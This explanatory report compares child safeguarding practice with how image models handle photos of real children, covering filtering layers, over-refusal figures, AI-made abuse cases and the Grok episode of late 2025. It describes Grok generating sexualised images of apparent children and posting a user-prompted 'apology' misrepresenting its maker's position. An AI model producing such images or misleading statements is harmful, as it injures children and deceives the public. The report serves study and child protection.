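# Child safeguarding practice and how image models should handle pictures of real children

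## What is child safeguarding, and where does it meet an image model?

Child safeguarding is the set of duties and routines through which schools, councils, health services and the police prevent harm to children and respond to signs of it. In English law a child is anyone under 18. The work starts well before anyone suspects abuse. The Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026* includes in its definition helping children as soon as problems emerge, protecting them from maltreatment (at home, outside it and online), supporting their healthy development, and making sure they grow up with safe and effective care.

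Image models are programs that make pictures from written descriptions. Many can also edit photographs that users upload. Some of those photographs show identifiable children, meaning real children whom other people could recognise from a face, a name or a school uniform. The company running the model then has to decide, usually within seconds, how to handle a request about a child it has never met from a user it cannot see. Schools and social workers have made related decisions for decades and have written down how they make them.

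### The English texts

Most of the English rules are in the *Children Act 1989* and two pieces of statutory guidance. The Act requires a court deciding a question about a child's upbringing to treat the child's welfare as its paramount consideration. It also sets out what councils owe to children who need help and when they must look into suspected harm.

The Department for Education's *Working together to safeguard children* covers cooperation between agencies. Police forces, social workers, sports clubs and private firms are among those who must follow it unless they have a good reason not to. The department's summary of its March 2026 revision, *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026), lists new references to online harms and a reminder that a child may face several kinds of harm at once.

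Schools and colleges have their own guidance, the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (2015), which the department regularly reissues. The 2026 edition has been in force since 1 September. It drops the shorter version of Part one, the chapter for all staff, so people who do not work directly with children, such as office staff, now read the full chapter too. The online-safety charity SWGfL points out in *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026) that the guidance's term "nudes and semi-nudes" now also covers pictures of under-18s that somebody has altered digitally or made entirely with AI.

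Neither piece of guidance was meant for image companies. *Working together* applies to organisations that have functions relating to children, and a general-purpose image service doesn't easily fit that description. Such a company can still use the thinking behind safeguarding practice, and three of its ideas apply directly to image requests.

### Thresholds, escalation and protection by default

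A threshold is the degree of suspicion or harm at which a response becomes permitted or required. Safeguarding has several, and they rise with the seriousness of the response. School staff who have any concern about a child's welfare should act on it immediately, usually by telling a colleague. Section 47 of the *Children Act 1989* requires a council to make enquiries once it has "reasonable cause to suspect" significant harm. Neither step requires proof. These low thresholds are tolerable because crossing them leads only to a conversation or an enquiry, not a finding of guilt.

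Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority or more information. In an English school that person is the designated safeguarding lead, a senior member of staff who receives concerns about children and decides what happens next. The lead may arrange support inside the school, begin an assessment of what help the family needs, or refer the child to the council's social care service. The Department for Education holds that no single practitioner can have a full picture of a child's circumstances. For example, a maths teacher may see little in a remark that seems significant to a lead who has already heard two others like it. Staff should not assume that somebody else has passed the concern on, and if a referral changes nothing for the child, they should consider taking the concern further.

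Protection by default means setting a system so that it protects a child unless someone gives a good reason to relax it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applies this idea in *Default settings*, the seventh standard in its code for online services that children use. Privacy settings must start at "high privacy" unless the company can demonstrate a compelling reason for a lower setting, taking account of the child's best interests. The ICO's reasoning is that many children never change the settings they are given. Since 5 February 2026, the law has also required services that children are likely to use to take account of "children's higher protection matters" in their design, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, a guide for businesses.

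The ICO wrote its standard for children who use a service. The argument for protective defaults is stronger for a child in somebody else's photograph, because she has no account or settings page and so cannot change the default herself.

### What happens to a request

OpenAI describes how its image service handles requests in its system cards, the accounts that a developer publishes of a model's risks, safeguards and test results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covered an earlier version, together give roughly this sequence:

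1. A language model checks the request against the company's policy before anything reaches the image model, and the service can refuse at this point. In the 2025 version the chat model did the job itself, by declining to start the image tool.
2. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about intent and policy, checks the text and any uploaded picture. The service also analyses the two in combination, to find edits that may be malicious. In the 2025 version, software from the child-safety organisation Thorn compared every upload with known child sexual abuse material (CSAM).
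3. If nothing has stopped the request, the image model makes the picture. The monitoring model then checks the result, and the service can still withhold it from the user.
4. Monitoring continues after the event, and the company may act against the account. In OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company commits itself to banning accounts that upload or request CSAM and to reporting them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

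Google's services for developers work similarly. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describe filters for the text, the input image when the user is editing, and the generated picture. For Gemini's image generation, Google Cloud lists "Celebrity or child" as a separate filter category and applies it to both prompts and outputs.

The layers overlap on purpose because each one misses some violations. For OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) on ChatGPT Images 2.0, testers wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures, and 685 of the 3,112 resulting images broke the rules. The check on images would have caught 598 of them, and the check on prompts 529. Together they would have caught 658, including 60 that the image check missed, leaving 27 undetected. These figures combine every kind of forbidden image, and OpenAI did not give separate ones for pictures of children.

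An extra layer also leads to over-refusal, which means turning down requests that the service's own policy allows. In OpenAI's 2025 tests with prompts from outside testers who were probing the limits, adding refusals by the chat model raised the score for avoiding forbidden output from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the score for accepting permitted requests from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts that resembled everyday use, acceptance fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%, though the gain in safety was also much smaller.

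### Editing a photograph and inventing a child

When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it let users generate a realistic picture of an invented child, within the service's other rules, but did not let them edit an uploaded photograph of a realistic-looking child. OpenAI presented the ban on edits as a rule for the launch and planned to evaluate whether it could safely allow them later.

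The line between invented and real children probably reflects the risk of exposing a particular child. An ordinary picture of a made-up boy on a bicycle exposes nobody, though some pictures of invented children, above all sexual ones, are still forbidden. An edit starts from a picture of a particular person, and a good edit keeps that person recognisable. OpenAI promotes ChatGPT Images 2.5 partly on its ability to change a picture's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its details. That improves the quality of an edited family snapshot, but it would also make a malicious edit more convincing to people who know the child.

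Edits are also harder to check than text-only requests, where the words convey nearly everything about what the user wants. An edit request can be worded unremarkably and still be harmful when applied to a particular picture. For example, an instruction to change someone's clothes may be routine for a photograph of an adult trying out an outfit but abusive for one of a twelve-year-old. A filter that reads only the text cannot distinguish between these requests, which is why it helps to analyse the text and image together.

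OpenAI is similarly cautious about uploads in other documents. The *Sora 2 System Card*, which covers a video model, describes launch restrictions on uploaded images of realistic people of any age and on all uploaded video. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's advice for developers who use its models, lists uploads and image editing among the features that make it especially important to assess possible misuse.

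Whether a user uploads a photo is only a rough guide, because what matters is whether the child in the resulting image is identifiable. An upload very reliably makes a child identifiable, but a user can also type a famous child's name and attach nothing. For that reason, OpenAI sought in 2025 to block realistic pictures of public figures who were minors.

### One photograph, two institutions

Suppose a man phones a secondary school, names a twelve-year-old pupil, says he is her uncle and asks the office to email him her latest school photograph.

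Most such callers are probably harmless, and the school can check. The office staff know who the girl is and have her parents' telephone numbers, so they can ring one of them to ask whether she has an uncle and whether they mind. They can also ask the caller why he wants the picture, or wait until tomorrow to answer, which would inconvenience people very little. If something about the call seems wrong, they tell the designated safeguarding lead, who may know things they don't, such as that a court has barred a relative from contact or that somebody made a similar call last term. Under the Department for Education's guidance, staff record concerns, decisions and the reasons for them in writing, so there would be a record of the first call if a second came in the spring.

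Now suppose the photograph is already on the school's website, and someone uploads it to an image editor with an instruction to alter it.

The service has the picture and the instruction. It may also have earlier messages in the conversation, the account's history and an estimate of whether the user is under 18. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can estimate whether the picture shows a child. But the service can't tell from any of this who the girl is or what relationship the user has to her. The user could be her mother making a birthday card, the girl herself, a classmate, or a man who has never met her, and the upload might look the same in every case. The service could ask, but it would have only the user's word, whereas the school has a parent's phone number on file.

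Classmates deserve attention as well as strangers. The Department for Education warns staff that children also abuse other children online, including by making and sharing nude images without consent, and it treats such abuse as a safeguarding matter for both the victim and the alleged perpetrator. A safeguarding lead may well know both pupils and what has happened between them, but an image company ordinarily wouldn't.

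Escalation inside the company closes only part of this gap. A human reviewer can look at more of the account than the model had, and OpenAI investigates further when it has evidence that abuse is continuing. But the reviewer still sees only the user's side of the story and can't consult the child's form teacher. A user whom one company turns away can also take the same file to another, which may have no record to start from.

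The image service has one advantage over the school office because it can read the user's instruction and stop the edit before the user receives anything. The office never learns what the caller does with the photograph and can't control its use after sending the file. If a user asks the service for a sexualised version of a child's photograph, the request is reason enough to refuse, even if the company knows nothing about the family.

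Not knowing the requester's relationship to the child matters most for requests that would be ordinary from a parent but troubling from someone else, such as changing the child's outfit or moving the child from a classroom to a beach. A school could resolve such a doubt by phoning the child's home, but an image service has to rely on a rule it set before the photograph arrived.

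## How are ordinary photographs of children being misused?

Rules for how image models handle pictures of real children should fit what people actually do with those pictures. Nearly all the documented misuse is sexual. Pupils make fake nude pictures of their classmates, blackmailers alter photographs from school websites and demand money, and offenders make new abuse images of children whose earlier abuse is already on the internet. The culprits' motives and tools vary considerably, and so does a mainstream image service's ability to stop them.

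### Pupils and their classmates

In 2023, parents in Almendralejo, a town in south-west Spain, told police that fake nude pictures of their daughters were going round WhatsApp groups. Twenty girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, according to *Harm without limits* (2026), a study of AI-made abuse imagery by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed. The study links 11 boys to making or sharing the pictures. According to Irish Legal News' *Spain*, one mother told Reuters that many girls had suffered anxiety attacks in silence because they feared being blamed. This fear makes safeguarding harder, because a school can't escalate a concern that no child has raised.

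The following year a youth court in Badajoz convicted 15 boys of 20 counts of creating child abuse material and 20 counts of offences against the girls' moral integrity. The boys were 13 to 15 years old, according to Futurism's *The minors used artificial intelligence applications to obtain manipulated images*. The court gave each of them a year's probation and ordered them to attend classes on gender equality and the responsible use of technology. Spain's data protection agency later fined those responsible. OECD's *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025) calls the fine the country's first sanction for AI-generated sexual content involving minors, presumably meaning the first under data protection law, since the court had already sentenced the boys.

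Two boys at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, admitted making about 350 images showing at least 59 girls under 18, according to an Associated Press report, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI to create 350* (Scolforo, 2026). There were other victims whom the authorities had not identified. In 2023 and 2024 the boys, both 14 at the time, took the girls' pictures from school photos, yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime chats, and merged them with sexual images of adults. Because some of the pictures came from yearbooks, a girl who stayed off social media could still have been a victim.

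The police learned of the fake nudes from a woman whose daughter had told her what a fellow student was doing, according to WHYY's *Pa. teens get probation after using AI to create fake nudes of* (2026). The scandal led to a student protest in 2024 and the departure of the school's leaders. What the school knew, and when, was still in dispute two years later. In March 2026, a lawyer for at least ten of the victims said he expected to bring a claim against the school.

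Pennsylvania normally holds juvenile hearings in private, but the judge opened this one, and more than 100 students and parents came. Girls described the shock of having to identify their own faces in pornographic pictures for detectives. They spoke of anxiety attacks, trouble with schoolwork and a fear that the images would resurface. One said all her friends had changed schools and she had needed trauma therapy even to walk around her neighbourhood. Another accused one of the boys of faking sympathy while girls confided in him, before they knew he had helped make the pictures.

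The judge put both boys on probation with 60 hours of community service, barred them from contact with the victims and ordered them to pay restitution. If they stay out of trouble, the court can expunge the case after two years. The judge told them that adults would probably have gone to state prison, and that he had not heard either of them apologise.

IWF also describes a Romanian pupil who made fake nudes of 11 girls at his school, and a far larger wave of cases in South Korea in 2024 that affected more than 200 schools and universities, as well as the military. More than 80% of the people police arrested there were teenagers. *Child sexual abuse material generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), a guide from the UK's National Crime Agency for people who work with children, explains that a young person may think of such a picture as "just a joke", or may mean to blackmail or hurt someone,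 and may not realise that making it is a crime.

Adults close to a child do this as well. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM whom investigators identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. The fact that a user knows the child in a picture therefore gives an image service little assurance that the request is safe.

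### Blackmail with school photographs

Strangers can also get children's pictures from schools, which publish many of them. *Schools given advice on image safety to keep ahead of threat from* (UK Safer Internet Centre, May 2026) described a case at an unnamed British secondary school. Criminals took pupils' pictures from the school's website and used AI to turn them into sexual images. They then sent the images to the school and threatened to spread them more widely unless it paid.

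The police called in the IWF, whose analysts confirmed around 150 of the pictures as child sexual abuse images. They made a hash of each one, a digital fingerprint computed from the image file, and added the hashes to a blocking list. Technology companies that use the list can check every upload against it and block matches without holding copies of the original pictures.

This protects the pupils against copies of those 150 images on services that use the list, but not against new images. Somebody who still has the website photographs can make another picture, and its hash will not be on the list until an analyst has seen it.

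It is uncertain how often this happens. The UK Safer Internet Centre wrote that such incidents did not yet appear to be widespread, though the police and charities it works with thought it "only a matter of time" before criminals targeted more schools. Schools Week's *More schools fear blackmail over pupil images posted online* found considerable alarm afterwards. Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises more than 1,300 schools, reported a surge of enquiries but had not yet had to help a school that had received a threat. The evidence for blackmail of whole schools in Britain is therefore limited to one well-described case, though the worry is justified. The case has already changed the advice schools get about publishing photographs.

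Blackmailers also approach children directly. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture, and the offender made one with AI and used the fake to demand real ones. Refusing to send anything no longer reliably protects a child from this kind of threat.

Girls appear in nearly all the AI-generated abuse images that the IWF assesses. But according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, boys were involved in 95% of the sexual blackmail reports that under-18s made in 2026 to Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual pictures of themselves taken down. That figure covers all sexual blackmail reported to the service, most of which may have nothing to do with AI.

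### New images of children who have already suffered abuse

Some offenders use AI to produce more abuse pictures from real ones. The IWF calls one of these victims "Olivia". Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and the pictures spread so widely that the charity's analysts know her face well. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained image models on the pictures and offered the models to others for free. One analyst told the IWF that some of the AI-made pictures of a known victim were more severe than the real ones.

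Photographs of abuse outlast the abuse. When the Canadian Centre for Child Protection surveyed survivors in 2017, before today's image models existed, nearly 70% said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the pictures, and 30% said this had already happened. People can now also use AI to create scenes that never took place. A survivor whom *The Guardian* called Megan said she worried that altered pictures could make it look as if she had enjoyed the abuse.

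The new pictures also hinder investigators. The IWF's experts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the event never happened. Police who don't recognise her could spend time searching for a child they think is in danger but who was rescued years ago.

Ordinary photographs are also used in the same trade. In December 2025, IWF analysts counted 202 custom models available to members of one dark web forum. Some reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims, and others those of child actors, influencers and young sports stars, whose everyday pictures are easy to find.

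### How many images, and how many children?

The IWF recorded 8,111 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, from 498 reports. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* classes 8,029 of these as realistic and 82 as drawings, cartoons or otherwise non-photographic items, which are also illegal in the UK. Of the realistic items, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The other 4,586 were still images, about 1% of all the still images of child sexual abuse that the IWF acted on that year, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

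In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, compares this with 4,512 for all of 2025, slightly below the IWF's annual figure. Using either 2025 figure, the six-month total was well over a third higher than the total for the previous year. The half-year figure covers only still images, so it isn't comparable with the 8,111 figure, which includes videos.

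These numbers cover only what one charity, the IWF, found. The IWF acknowledges that they depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. They also leave out material that people keep on their own computers or share over encrypted networks. The true amount is almost certainly larger, but nobody knows by how much. A rise in the count is good evidence that the problem is growing, but it is not a reliable measure of how fast.

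American figures are much bigger and harder to interpret. NCMEC received 67,000 reports with some link to generative AI in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025. That looks like a twentyfold increase, but NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) explains that 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services and contained no actionable information. Most of the rest fall into these groups:

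- more than 145,000 reports of people using AI tools to alter CSAM files, without any written instructions in the report
- more than 133,000 with too little information to show how AI came into the case
- more than 30,000 about users who tried to make CSAM by uploading images and typing instructions
- more than 12,000 about CSAM that had turned up in the data used to train AI models
- more than 7,000 about users who had made or possessed AI-generated CSAM.

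Many of these reports therefore involve no new picture of any child. Old abuse images in a company's training data are a serious finding, but they don't indicate a new victim.

Children's own reports come closer to the experience of victims. Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that the imagery in 268 of the 420 reports met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026), "faked" reflects the child's own judgement and covers the use of ordinary photo-editing software as well as AI. The service first let children report that imagery was faked in 2025, so there is no longer-term trend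 to examine. The figures also include only children who knew about the picture, knew about the service and felt able to use it.

Surveys can reach children who told nobody about the abuse. UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol estimate that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in a single year. In some of those countries, this was one child in 25. According to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), interviewers visited a nationally representative sample of households in each country and surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17, along with about 1,000 parents or carers. The researchers then estimated the number of children affected in each country from the survey rate, the country's population and its estimated share of children online.

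This survey is probably the best available evidence on how many teenagers this happens to, but one in 25 is only about 40 children in a sample of 1,000. Sampling error alone could move that rate by more than a percentage point either way. The estimate misses children who have never seen the fakes made of them, and it may include some who assumed that a picture existed because a classmate said so. The survey also left out everyone under 12, although children who looked seven to ten were the largest group in the AI-generated images that the IWF assessed in 2025, at 44%. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* itself describes the overall evidence on children and AI as sparse.

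In Britain 60% of eight- to 17-year-olds fear that someone may use AI to make inappropriate or sexual pictures of them or their friends, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre. That is a good reason for schools to take the subject seriously, but the figure doesn't help estimate how many children become victims.

These figures can't be meaningfully added together, because they count different things and may overlap. In Lancaster, one girl's remark to her mother led to a case with two offenders, at least 59 victims and about 350 images. That case would look tiny in a count of reports but quite large in a count of images. WHYY gives 59 as the number of images, probably confusing it with the number of girls. The same child may also appear many times in the IWF's image totals, since some offenders make large sets of pictures of one child. A British teenager who uses Report Remove may be included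 in both the charity's count of reports and its count of images. A report to NCMEC about a failed attempt may involve no AI-generated image.

### Humiliation, faked violence and faked kidnapping

A picture can harm a child without being sexual. Someone could edit a photograph to show a boy wetting himself in assembly or a girl at a fight she had no part in, or send parents a ransom demand with a fake picture of their daughter tied to a chair. An image editor that can move a child from a classroom to a beach can also make these pictures.

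There is little evidence on how often people make non-sexual fake images of children. NCMEC lists AI bullying among the risks to children and notes that classmates often make the fake pictures or videos, which can then circulate in schools, but it gives no separate figure for non-sexual material. The IWF's figures cover sexual imagery and NCMEC's tipline takes reports of sexual exploitation, so a fake picture of a beating would normally appear in neither. UNICEF's figure of 1.2 million covers only sexually explicit deepfakes.

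The shortage of figures is therefore weak evidence that these harms are rare. Faked kidnapping seems plausible, because the criminals in the British school case already had the pupils' photographs and the tools, and they wanted money. There is even less evidence about faked violence. A school might well file a humiliating picture as bullying without recording that a pupil had made it with AI.

### What a mainstream service can prevent

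Much of the worst material comes from outside mainstream services. IWF describes open-source image models as the preferred tool of offenders who make AI abuse imagery. People can download these models and run them on their own computers, so no company sees the requests or can refuse them. The charity's analysts have seen members of dark web forums warn one another against cloud services for fear of surveillance, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use them. A stricter policy at a large image company would have little effect on the models trained on Olivia's pictures. Criminal law may do more, and the UK has made it an offence to adapt a model for this purpose or to pass such a model on.

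Some offenders are less careful. NCMEC's 30,000 reports of people who uploaded images and typed instructions must come largely from services that were able to notice. Checking uploads against lists of known abuse images can catch some of these requests, but it can't flag an ordinary photograph from a school website, because that photograph isn't on any list. In those cases, the service has to judge the change that the user wants.

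Mainstream services probably have the most influence over what classmates do to one another. A 14-year-old who acts on impulse is likely to begin with whatever is already on his phone. A refusal there may make him stop and think, or it may send him to a dedicated nudification tool. The IWF says these tools are widely available and take minimal effort to use, and the British government is moving to ban them. No published study shows how many pupils would give up and how many would go elsewhere. Public information is limited even in the Lancaster case, where the victims' lawyer was still hoping in March 2026 that legal proceedings would establish which platforms the boys had used.

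Blackmailers have more reason to persist, since they expect money, but refusals can still hinder them. The IWF cites estimates that open-source models lag several months behind the best commercial ones, so a criminal turned away by commercial services has to settle for somewhat less convincing pictures, at least for a while. The charity warns that this gap is narrowing. Companies that host or carry pictures can later use the blocking list to help stop the images from spreading.

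Mainstream services may not always refuse to make sexual images of real children. In March 2026, three teenagers in Tennessee sued Elon Musk's company xAI, claiming that its Grok tools had turned real photographs of them into sexually explicit images. Scolforo reported that they want to represent thousands of other people who, according to the lawsuit, suffered the same thing as minors.

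## What went wrong when Grok could edit anyone's photograph?

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which in late 2025 also owned the social network X. Users can make requests of Grok by mentioning its public X account in a reply to someone else's post. In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let people alter photographs this way. A user who saw a picture of a girl could ask for a version without her clothes, and Grok would often post one publicly.

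On X, a single public request to Grok both created an image and published it, whereas the schoolboys in Almendralejo and Lancaster had to make their pictures and then share them. Lawfare explained that if the user made the request in a reply, the person who had posted the photograph also received a notification, so each new image reached its target directly. OpenAI had been more cautious nine months earlier, when it barred edits of children's photographs at launch.

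### Two weeks on X

The Independent dates the editing feature to 29 December, but people had already been misusing Grok for months. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that assesses technology for families, traces sexual deepfakes from Grok's X account, including some of children, back to the summer of 2025.

The number of images Grok posted rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many of the requests were to undress women and children in real photographs or to put them in sexual poses.

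For several days, the nearest thing to an explanation came from Grok's own posts. One widely noticed post was an apology for a picture of two girls, aged roughly 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) reports that Grok generated the apology because a user asked for one, and that xAI itself had said nothing. Another post from Grok's account, quoted by Fatimah (2026) in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, read "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A chatbot can write an apology as easily as any other text, so neither post is good evidence of what xAI knew or planned.

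X's safety team made the first official statement on 3 January, saying that X removes illegal content, including CSAM, and warning that people who prompted Grok to make such material could lose their accounts and face legal consequences. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) points out that the team did not apologise for how Grok worked or announce any change to it. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Grok was still producing pictures of women in transparent swimwear on request.

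On 9 January (8 January in Conger and colleagues' account), X limited Grok's image generation and editing on the network to paying users. On 14 January, two weeks after Musk's bikini picture, X said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's X account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The company said it had "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation".

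### How many of the pictures showed children?

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that studies online abuse and disinformation. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days, starting on 29 December. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, and 101 of those as showing likely children, according to the results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. From this sample, CCDH estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

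The figure of 23,338 is an estimate based on 101 sampled pictures, each of which represents about 231 in the full set. Another random sample of the same size would have contained a slightly different number. The usual 95% margin for a count of 101 is about 20 either way, or roughly twice the square root of the count, which gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 images in the full set. The estimate of 3 million sexualised images has a sampling margin of only about 1%, because it is based on nearly 13,000 sampled images.

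Mistakes in judging the pictures could widen the range further. CCDH used AI to help sort the images. Its spokesperson said in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* that the sample was manually reviewed. Even a careful reviewer can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in an altered photograph. Small error rates matter because sexualised adults outnumbered apparent children in the sample by more than 120 to one. If reviewers had mistaken one adult in 500 for a child, about 26 of the 101 pictures would be in the wrong category. They may also have mistaken some older teenagers for adults, which would make the estimate too low.

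CCDH defined "sexualised" broadly, to cover people in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. Some pictures of children that fit this definition would be criminal, but others might not be. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated and spread at least 23,000 CSAM images. That overstates the finding, because 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and CCDH's category is wider than CSAM.

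Like the IWF's totals, the estimate counts images rather than children, and some of the images may not show a real person. CCDH did not say in its report how many of the images were made without the consent of the people in them, according to SpaceDaily.

Two other studies examined the same flood of images in different ways:

| Study | Images examined | Period | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
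| CCDH | 20,000, chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted sorting with manual review | 65% sexualised; 101 images (0.5%) sexualised and showing likely children |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | One AI model to find women, another to find sexual content, and a manual check of a selection | At least 41% sexualised images of women; no estimate for children |
| AI Forensics, as reported by Fortune | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | Analysis of the people's apparent age and clothing | 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, including 30 images of young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes |

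CCDH's figure of 65% is unsurprisingly higher than the New York Times team's 41%, since CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and the Times team meant its figure to be conservative. The gap between the two counts of young people is harder to interpret. AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, found 30 such images in 20,000, less than a third of CCDH's rate. But most of its study period came before Musk's post, it reported on a narrower range of clothing, and its age group included 18-year-olds, who are adults.

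The other two studies therefore don't confirm the figure of 23,338, but they give little reason to doubt its rough size. Sexualised pictures of apparent children seem to have been a small share of Grok's output, but Grok produced millions of images in under two weeks, so even half of one per cent is a very large number.

### What the published instructions show

xAI publishes instructions for Grok on GitHub, a website for sharing code. These are standing directions that the language model receives along with each user's request. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* quotes a set of safety rules that took priority over all other instructions. The rules forbade Grok to help users who "clearly intend to engage" in creating or sharing CSAM, or in exploiting children sexually in other ways.

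Under the same rules, Grok had to "assume good intent" and avoid "worst-case assumptions without evidence", and the words "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage.

In a request for a sexual picture, a word like "teenager" or "girl" may be the only clue to age in the text, yet the rule told the model not to read much into it. The rule is correct that such words can describe adults, since some teenagers are 18 or 19 and many people call grown women girls. Together, the published rules gave the user the benefit of the doubt about both age and motive, which set a high threshold for refusal. Whether a service should ever assume good intent in such cases depends on how harmful its mistakes would be.

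It is much less clear that the rules caused the pictures. The rules last changed about two months before the Ars Technica article, so they were probably already in place when there were far fewer images. The editing feature and Musk's publicity for it were new in late December.

The published rules may also have differed from the ones in use. In July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts, xAI blamed a line in Grok's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that this line did not appear in the history of the instructions xAI had published.

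Even the correct instructions would describe only one layer of protection. Outsiders don't know whether Grok also filtered uploads and finished pictures, as OpenAI does, or how well any such filters worked. Riana Pfefferkorn, commenting on the case for PBS, said she couldn't see Grok's internal safety systems. She also thought effective safeguards were hard to build, even for a company acting in good faith, because users are so inventive in getting round them.

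Another possible explanation is that Grok's safety team was too small. Vergnolle cites reports of internal documents that put the team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of the year, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users, according to an outside estimate. A team that small would have struggled to test a new editing feature thoroughly before launch.

In a lawsuit that Virginia filed in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleges that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users. He calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The suit quotes the "assume good intent" rules as evidence. If the case reaches trial, internal records may show how much those rules mattered.

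### Did the restrictions protect children?

Limiting the feature to paying users cut the number of images substantially, according to Conger and colleagues, so it probably spared some people. The limit may have been most useful against teenagers acting on impulse, who are less likely to have a bank card to hand. A payment record could also help the police trace an offender.

But the limit only restricted who could make the pictures on X. Futurism (2026) pointed out that paying users could still have Grok undress people. Grok's free web version also kept producing graphic sexual images, including some of apparent children. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the limit "simply made that generation profitable".

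Payment is an especially weak barrier against adults who are close to a child. In July 2026, a girl joined the class action that three Tennessee teenagers had started against xAI in March. According to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026), she alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at age 11, and that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other tools. If that is true, a subscription fee would probably not have deterred him.

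Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. A national block can take effect quickly and doesn't depend on the company's cooperation. But it also stops every harmless use of the service, and it restricts only users inside the country, so a man in Britain could still have edited a picture of a girl in Kuala Lumpur. A company leaves the same gap if it switches off a feature only in countries where the law forbids it.

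British law also allows a block, but Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, would have to persuade a court to order one. Ofcom has said that the threshold for such orders is high and that it is unlikely to seek them routinely, given their effect on freedom of expression.

The restriction of 14 January was better targeted than the other two because it applied to the edit, regardless of who asked for it or where they were. When Conger and colleagues looked at Grok's X account afterwards, it was largely ignoring requests to put women in bikinis but still producing pictures of them in other close-fitting clothes.

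A rule about "revealing clothing" also works poorly for pictures of children, because an ordinary holiday photograph may show a child in a swimming costume, and a picture of a fully dressed child in a sexual pose can be abusive. A safeguard for children has to consider the whole picture, including the pose and the setting.

More seriously, the restriction did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual images in private. According to Indicator, the IWF had already found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app was still undressing real people after the new restriction. Virginia's lawsuit treats this as deception as well as a safety failure, because X had told the public that it was preventing such edits.

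Removing pictures after publication was not very reliable either. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, at least a week after they were posted. That is only about 29 pictures, so the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Taking down a post also doesn't remove the copies that people have already saved.

### The British investigations

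Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026. It wanted to know whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal images spreading on its network, done enough to prevent this, and removed the images quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

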